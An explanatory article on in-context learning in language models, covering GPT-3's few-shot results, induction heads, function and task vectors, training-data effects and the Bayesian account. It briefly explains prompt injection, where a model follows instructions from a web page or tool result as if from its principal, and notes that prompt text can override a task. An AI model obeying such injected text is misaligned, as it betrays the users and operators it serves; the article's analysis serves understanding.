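# In-context learning in large language models: how models use the information they are given, and how that exposes them to adversarial input

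## What is in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to change what it does because of text in its prompt, with no change to the numbers inside the model. The prompt is all the text the model reads before it produces its next word. A short prompt might hold three English words with their translations, and a fourth word without one:

```
bread -> pain
milk -> lait
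water -> eau
apple ->
```

A capable model continues the last line with "pomme". The three finished pairs show that the task is to translate into French, although none of the four lines contains the word "French" or an instruction to translate. If the French words are replaced with Spanish ones, the same model writes "manzana". Without the three pairs, "apple ->" could continue in many ways. Nobody retrains the model between these attempts, so the numbers inside it stay the same.

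The example is trivial, but most practical uses of language models depend on the same ability. A model can summarise a contract that two companies signed yesterday because the contract is in the prompt. But this ability also means that false or deliberately misleading text in a prompt can steer the model.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model that drew wide attention to in-context learning in 2020, a token covered about 0.7 of a word on average. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this step thousands of times produces an answer several pages long.

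The calculation depends on the model's weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3 was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

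Pre-training produces a model that is good at predicting text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some companies publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, although its production models do not yet fully match it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in a similar way to train its Claude models, and the document includes a similar warning.

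Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that stack many layers of two components, attention and feedforward layers. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. At the last arrow in the word list, the model can therefore take in something from every French word above it. (Attention components known as induction heads do part of the work of continuing a repeated pattern.)

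Feedforward layers process each token separately and hold much of what the model retains from training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes attention and feedforward layers as opposite extremes, because attention responds afresh to every token while the feedforward layers do not change after training.

The context window is the largest amount of text a model can read at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Current models have windows of hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, enough for whole books.

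### The definition of 2020

Before GPT-3, adapting a pre-trained model to a task usually meant fine-tuning it, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to avoid this step. They described two nested loops of learning. The outer loop is pre-training, which changes the weights. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", happens within a single prompt when someone uses the trained model, and does not change the weights.

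Pre-training (the outer loop) can produce in-context learning (the inner loop) because ordinary text contains small repeated tasks. A web page may hold a vocabulary list, a column of worked sums or a series of questions with answers. A model that can tell from the first few entries what kind of list it is reading will predict the rest better. Pre-training therefore adjusts the weights in ways that build this skill, without anyone programming it explicitly.

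Brown and colleagues distinguished prompts by the number of demonstrations, or worked examples, that they contain:

- A zero-shot prompt has an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations.
- A one-shot prompt adds a single demonstration, which is close to how people often explain a task to one another.
- A few-shot prompt has as many demonstrations as the window allows, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3.

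The list of French words is a few-shot prompt with three demonstrations and no instruction. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, put this kind of prompt into a formula. Let *x* be the query and *Y* a set of possible answers. Let *C* be the demonstrations, with or without an instruction. The model *M* gives each possible answer *y* a score, and the prediction is the answer with the highest one:

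$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} f_M(y, C, x)$$

In the word list, *x* is "apple" and *C* holds the three pairs, which make "pomme" score higher than "manzana". In-context learning works only through *C* and leaves *M* unchanged, unlike fine-tuning.

GPT-3 is an old model, but its scores show how much the effect of demonstrations can vary. For one test, Brown and colleagues chose a task that was unlikely to occur in the training data. They put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of 10,000 common English words, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to recover the original word. With 100 demonstrations, GPT-3 got 66.9% right. With only one, its scores on this puzzle and others like it were at most half as high, and with none it could rarely solve any of them. Brown and colleagues also tested models of several sizes, and on the symbol puzzle the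 larger models gained more from each added demonstration. No model of any size could restore a reversed word, even with 100 demonstrations.

Demonstrations helped less on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3 already answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, compared with 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. A worked trivia question rarely contains the answer to another one, so the demonstrations probably helped by showing the model what sort of answer to give. On WebQuestions, another question set, accuracy rose much more, from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with a few. Brown and colleagues suggested that its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 was trained on.

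One demonstration is not always better than none. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though the prompt with no demonstrations also had a different layout.

The word "learning" thus covers tasks that depend on examples to very different degrees. GPT-3 could barely attempt one puzzle without examples, but it could answer most of a quiz without any. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. Later experiments investigated this question.

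### A narrow sense and a broad one

For Brown and colleagues, an instruction, a few demonstrations or both could specify the task. Many later writers narrowed the term to learning from demonstrations. Dong and colleagues define in-context learning as learning a task from a few examples, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses the same definition. This narrow sense suits experiments because a researcher can add demonstrations one at a time and measure the effect of each.

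Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that learning from demonstrations is one small part of a wider ability. They compare two ideal predictors, one that sees everything so far in a sequence and one that sees only the current item and its position. They propose that training on sequences where the first predictor does better will produce some kind of in-context learning.

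By that standard, ordinary reading counts as in-context learning. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, "it" refers to the suitcase. A model must combine several parts of the sentence to get this right. Following an instruction such as "Translate English to French" also counts, and even models without post-training can follow such instructions to some degree. Lampinen and colleagues include role prompts too. In one experiment they cite, a line that introduced the translation as the work of a masterful translator gave better results than a simple few-shot prompt. They also include continuing a numerical series with a trend and a seasonal pattern, a task with no clear division between question and answer.

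Models can also learn facts in context. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. One word was "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a gift and that the speaker loved to play at home. Because the word was invented, GPT-3 could not have learned its meaning in training and had to get it from one line of the prompt.

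A drawback of the broad sense is that it covers nearly everything a language model does with text. It may group quite different processes under one name, and a finding about demonstrations may not hold for instructions or documents. Lampinen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the mechanisms behind different kinds of in-context learning interfere with one another.

The broad sense is the useful one for studying exposure to bad input, though, because a false document or a hostile web page can influence a model without resembling a demonstration. From here on, "in-context learning" refers to the broad sense and "learning from demonstrations" to the narrow one.

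### Fine-tuning and stored memory

Fine-tuning affects every later conversation because it changes the weights, whereas the effect of a prompt ends with the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, so whatever the model picked up from one prompt is gone at the next call unless somebody supplies it again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes in-context learning as "ephemeral and memoryless" for the same reason. Behrouz and colleagues compare the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. In this comparison, the old memories correspond to what the model learned in training, and the present moment corresponds to the context window.

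Chatbots nevertheless appear to remember earlier messages in a conversation, because the application sends them to the model again with each new one. Between conversations, the application may save notes about the user and copy them into a later prompt. OpenAI lists memory and custom instructions as product features separate from the model. This kind of memory is also in-context learning, using text that a program stores and adds to the prompt.

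An answer can therefore draw on both parametric knowledge and external information. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without help from the prompt. External information is in the prompt but not in the model's weights. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict.

### How external information enters a prompt

The simplest route is a person typing. Two others need a program between the model and the world.

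Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model access to a collection of documents. A program searches the collection for passages relevant to the user's question and places the best ones in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Researchers call this "open-book" answering. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 "closed-book", without retrieved passages, and its 68.0% on TriviaQA with one demonstration equalled the score of a fine-tuned system that searched an index of 21 million documents. But retrieval can supply information that a model's weights cannot, such as this morning's share prices or the contents of a private database.

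An agent is a model that acts through tools, reads the results and continues. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompt and calls the tools the model selects, such as a web browser. It then adds the output to the next prompt and repeats these steps until the task is done. An agent can therefore read a lot of text that no person has looked at first.

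Each route gives control over the wording to different people:

| Route | How the text gets into the prompt | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user types or pastes it | The user, or the author of the pasted text |
| Uploaded document | The user attaches a file and the application adds its contents | The document's author, who may be a stranger to the user |
| Retrieval | A search program copies in passages | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection |
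| Tool result | The harness runs a tool and copies in the output | The tool's operator or, for a web page or an email, its author |
| Saved notes | The application copies in text from earlier sessions | Whoever wrote the notes, which may be the model, and indirectly the authors of anything the notes draw on |

An application's developer usually adds instructions that the user may never see. According to Anthropic's constitution, Claude serves Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's models, and the end users. The author of a retrieved web page is usually none of these.

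### One stream of tokens

All text reaches the model as part of a single sequence, in which role tags mark where each piece comes from. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the prompt format of its gpt-oss models, defines five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Special tokens mark the beginning and end of each message, and the role's name appears near the start.

In the guide's example, the developer's message asks for a friendly tone and provides a weather tool. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a line of reasoning and a request to the tool. The application runs the tool and adds the result, sunny and 20 degrees, as a message with the tool's tag. It then sends the whole sequence back to the model, from the opening system message to the weather data, followed by a tag that opens the assistant's next message. The model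 then predicts the next token, as it always does.

The roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool, from highest to lowest. An early version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) specified that the application, not the model, assigns the roles. It also let developers use the user role as a catch-all for data they wanted to give the model, so the user had not necessarily written the text that followed a "user" tag.

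Role tags are tokens that give the model evidence about the source of text. Post-training can teach the model to act on that evidence, but the tags do not isolate one part of the prompt from another. Attention computes queries, keys and values the same way for a sentence from a web page as for one from the developer. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction from a source such as a web page as though it came from someone the model serves.

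## How does a network find and use a pattern in its prompt?

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Every position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, and each head and feedforward layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers can see which earlier tokens a head draws on, and they can disable the head and measure how well the model performs without it.

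### Induction heads

Suppose that token B follows token A early in a text and that A then appears again: A B ... A. An induction head makes B more probable as the next token. For example, a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now breaks off after another "Mrs". Treating each word as one token, the network works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" attends from every token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
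2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Mrs", and compares it with keys that contain these records. The best match is the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

The procedure works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in training, because the heads compare tokens with one another rather than relying on stored word pairs. It normally needs two layers because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. In this basic form, the match depends only on which tokens appeared and in what order, not on who wrote the text or whether it is true.

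To find induction heads, researchers give a model a series of random tokens and then repeat the series. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, score each head on a series of *s* tokens by its average attention to the right place:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the second occurrence of token *i* to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that always attends there scores 1.

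*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer induction-head circuit can blend several estimates of the next token as well as copy exactly. When its attention is very sharp, the circuit counts only the tokens that followed exact matches of the recent text, but as attention becomes less sharp, it also gives some weight to shorter matches and to how common each token is overall.

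### The evidence that induction heads matter

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the main early case for induction heads, based on a study of 34 transformers at many points during training. The study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

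This gain appeared suddenly: it stayed below 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same part of training. Single-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

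Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the sudden change, a model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The mechanism that helps the model with repeated text also misleads it when the text departs from its pattern.

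The shared timing is only a correlation. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

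The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means disabling a component in a trained model. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the gain from context disappeared when the induction heads were gone. In small models with feedforward layers the gain also fell, but there attention and feedforward layers can produce it jointly, which makes the share due to induction heads harder to determine. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their evidence accordingly:

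| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feedforward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Their argument for large models relied partly on examples of heads that did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that passed the random-token test also linked words to their counterparts across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. This looks like induction with a looser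 kind of match, but a few examples are not enough to establish how much of a large model's ability depends on it.

Later ablations extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and made a model with 3 billion weights much worse at it. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. However, these sequences suit induction heads well, and much of what people ask of a language model does not consist of repeated tokens.

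### Function vectors and task vectors

A model can continue "apple ->" with "pomme" even though "pomme" does not occur in the prompt, so it cannot be copying the answer. It must infer the task from the demonstrations and then apply the French it learned in training. In 2023, two groups found that models carry a compact internal signal for the task, which researchers can extract and insert into the model while it processes another prompt.

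Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this signal. They first ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each head's average output. Next they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They ran the model on these spoiled prompts, replacing the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. The effect of head *a* is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

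$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt})$$

Here $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the head's average output for task *t*. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, Todd and colleagues selected the 10 heads with the largest effects across all tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task:

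$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

They then gave the model a query with no demonstrations and added the function vector about a third of the way through its layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They counted only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restored. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about a word's meaning, adding the vector for opposites raised the share of completions containing the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

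Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector sets off a calculation in the layers that follow, rather than containing the answer itself. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to find such vectors, by ranking heads according to how far their output on a task departs from their usual output.

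Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced a prompt's demonstrations with a vector taken from a single position. Their prompts contained demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and ended with a query and an arrow. They recorded the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer, using a dummy query so that the vector would not contain information about the real one. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replaced the vector at that arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks and several models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. With neither the demonstrations nor the recorded vector, the models reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

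In a further test, the demonstrations showed one task while the inserted vector came from another. In one case, the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense, and the vector came from prompts that turned "go" into "going". The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The vector therefore largely overrides the demonstrations, even though the model still has access to them. In normal use, the text of the prompt produces this vector, so whoever controls that text has a way to change the task.

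Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, and they did not explain how the network builds the vector from the demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector combines the demonstrations and acts like a single representative demonstration.

### Which heads matter more in larger models

Induction heads and function vectors offer competing explanations of how models learn from demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For each model, it lists the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by contribution to function vectors. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But heads on one list tended to score fairly high on the other measure too,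 so ablating them could give misleading results.

Disabling either the induction heads or the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared any head that was in both groups. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a great deal, and the difference between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two groups had about the same effect.

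By contrast, the gain between token 50 and token 500 depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three newer models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two measures. A model can predict a long text better because names and phrases recur in it, without becoming better at inferring a task from examples.

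Function-vector heads may still depend on induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt studied the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as the heads took on their later role, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

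Şahin and colleagues tested this idea by removing most of the training signal for copying. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total. This model formed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's.

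The copying-deprived model still learned tasks whose answers must come from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying an answer that happened to occur in a demonstration. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, the copying-deprived model scored higher, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. It learned these tasks at about the same stage of training as the normal model and also developed function-vector heads. Some copying survived, so induction may still play a small role, but this kind of learning does not require the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues observed.

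*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing induction heads during training weakens in-context learning and that encouraging them strengthens it. But it measures in-context learning by the gain on late tokens, which according to Şahin and colleagues mostly reflects copying, so the reported effect may be mainly on copying.

### What kind of training data produces the ability

Training a network to predict the next token does not guarantee that it will learn from its prompt. It can instead store every association in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of the training data favour each kind of learning.

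The researchers trained small transformers on images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight images with their labels and then a ninth image to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. To test for in-context learning, they randomly labelled two characters the network had never seen as 0 and 1, so that it could find the answer only in the sequence.

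Several properties made in-context learning stronger:

- Burstiness: items occur in clusters, as a name does within one news story. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times.
- Many rare classes: in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer.
- Changing meanings: it also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as "bank" means different things in different articles.
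- Variation within a class: twenty people's drawings of a character worked better than one repeated image.

Natural language has all of these properties. In most of the experiments, whatever strengthened in-context learning weakened in-weights learning. The two coexisted when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the probability of the *x*-th most common item is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ near 1, as in many languages, the network memorised the common characters and used the sequence for new ones. Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time, did not learn in context from the same data even when they were the same size.

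In-context learning can also disappear with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a similar set-up but trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier experiments had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning peaked and then faded as the network came to rely on information stored in its weights, even though the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks did not prevent this. More classes slowed the decline, a moderate Zipf distribution delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

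In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer network replaced the lost ability with a mixture of the two strategies. The network recalled a character's label from training but could use it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The induction heads in the second layer remained almost unchanged, but they served a different strategy because the heads in the first layer began attending to the current token instead of the previous one. In-context learning persisted when the final image was an exact copy of one in the sequence.

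### Four strategies in one small network

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give the most complete account of how data diversity leads to one mechanism or another. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, here ten, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, so a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely. The researchers drew *K* random tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them, so *K* measures the diversity of the data. They then tested each network on sequences from these chains and from new ones.

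Take the short sequence 3 7 3 7 3 1 3. A network that only counts states will predict another 3, the most frequent state, although 3 has never followed 3. A network that counts pairs will find that 7 followed 3 twice and 1 followed it once, and will favour 7. Both methods work on chains the network has never seen. Alternatively, the network can use the sequence to identify which of the *K* training chains produced it, and then apply a transition table stored in its weights. This needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it fails on new chains. The combinations give four phases:

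| Phase | Evidence in the sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (generalizing) | How often each state occurs | Follows those frequencies |
| G2 (generalizing) | Which state follows which | Follows what came after earlier occurrences of the current state |
| M1 (memorizing) | How often each state occurs | Uses the stored table of the chain that fits best |
| M2 (memorizing) | Which state follows which | Uses the stored table of the chain that fits best |

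Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by disabling one connection at a time. In G1, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and a feedforward layer turns that average into a prediction. M1 starts from the same average but combines it with the current state to retrieve a stored table.

The G2 circuit is a "statistical induction head". Its first layer records the previous state at each position, and its second finds all earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over the states that followed them.

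The M2 circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head, also begins by recording the previous state. A feedforward layer then converts each neighbouring pair of states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and a final feedforward layer, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

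$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. When the researchers replaced chain A's vector with one from chain B, the network read a sequence from A but predicted with B's transition table. Hendel and colleagues saw a closely similar result when they inserted a conflicting task vector into a language model. The feedforward layer is essential because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. A linear average over pairs would retain only how often each state occurs, not which state follows which.

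All the networks started in G1. When *K* was below about 94 chains, the network moved to M1 and then gradually to M2. Above 94, it moved abruptly to G2. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it eventually left G2 for M2, so its ability to handle new chains was temporary, like the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. Above 7,000, the researchers expect it to stay in G2 indefinitely.

The lower threshold results from a race between the G2 circuit and memorization. The G2 circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the value of *K*, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and receives more of the training signal, while the other falls behind. Near 94 chains, some networks reached G2 quickly and others did not reach it during the experiment, although they differed only in their random starting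 point. Slowing the formation of the G2 circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on capacity. A network with too many chains to store cannot gain from memorizing, however long it trains. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how the time spent in G2 grew with *K*, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the M2 circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the final feedforward stage cut the threshold tenfold, while changing the stage that encodes pairs made little difference. Retrieving the right table is therefore harder for the network than identifying the chain.

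Gibson and colleagues also explained why G2 appears so abruptly. They reduced the induction circuit to two main parameters, the strength $\delta$ with which the first layer attends to the previous state and the strength $\beta$ with which the second layer matches that record. Both start near zero, and neither is much use without the other. But slight statistical regularities in the sequences push both upwards:

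$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here *t* is training time, *N* is the length of the sequence and $H_N$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. The positive constants $I$ and $F_1$ depend on the chains. The loss hardly changes for a long time, then falls steeply once both parameters are large enough. Slow, steady growth inside the network can therefore produce a sudden improvement. The predicted relation between sequence length and the time before this drop also held in a standard transformer, but only with a simple training algorithm and a particular way of encoding positions.

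### From small networks to language models

Researchers can trace an entire circuit in a small network and repeat the network's training many times under different conditions. This can show that a transformer is able to carry out a procedure and which data lead it to do so, but not how much a large language model relies on that procedure. The importance of induction heads, for example, changes between models with 70 million and 7 billion weights. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 are likewise specific to a network with ten states and vectors of 64 numbers, and ordinary text has no countable list of tasks.

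The division of labour may carry over to large models. Gibson and colleagues propose that early layers of a large model gather evidence from parts of the prompt, attention pools it into a task vector, and later layers use the vector to process the query. Todd and colleagues' transplants fit this account, because they worked best in the early and middle layers. But researchers have not traced a complete circuit of this kind in a large language model.

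As another check, *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests copies of language models saved during pre-training on a task where copying and following definitions give different answers. A prompt defines endings for invented words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

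Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size did not explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied while a much newer Qwen model with 1.7 billion followed the definitions. Early in pre-training, the closest example influenced OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not reliably write the answer without a list of choices until about 3.6 trillion.

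These changes came hundreds of billions of tokens after the stage at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The use of context was still improving late in training, with no sign on this task of the fading seen in small networks. Other models developed less regularly. Of the sixteen training runs that Yang and colleagues examined, eleven never became accurate at the task, and in some runs the influence of the closest example fell and then rose again.

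## What kind of inference does in-context learning carry out?

Induction heads and task vectors explain how information travels from the examples in a prompt to the place where the model needs it. They don't explain what rule the model as a whole follows to turn those examples into an answer. Researchers have proposed two main accounts. In the Bayesian account, the model infers which task from its training probably produced the prompt. In the gradient-descent account, it fits a small temporary model to the examples, using the same kind of method that trained its weights.

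### Inferring a hidden task

Ordinary documents tend to keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that a model learns in pre-training to recognise the kind of document it is reading, and that the same skill produces in-context learning. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model infers what the examples have in common and continues with "Polish".

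In mathematical terms, the model averages over every task $\theta$ that could have produced the prompt and gives more weight to the more probable ones:

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\,P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the probability of the task before the model processes the prompt, and $P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The prior comes from training and is implicit in the model's weights. The posterior also depends on the prompt, so it can change while the weights stay fixed.

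Suppose there are only two tasks, A and B, and A starts out as the more probable by 9 to 1. Each demonstration is four times as likely under B as under A. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, each one multiplies the odds for B by four:

| Demonstrations | Odds, B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

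A model does not have to store these odds anywhere to fit the account. Its predictions only have to change as if it did.

However, few-shot prompts differ from ordinary documents, since a biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the confusion that these jumps cause. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that the task in the prompt is one of those behind that text.

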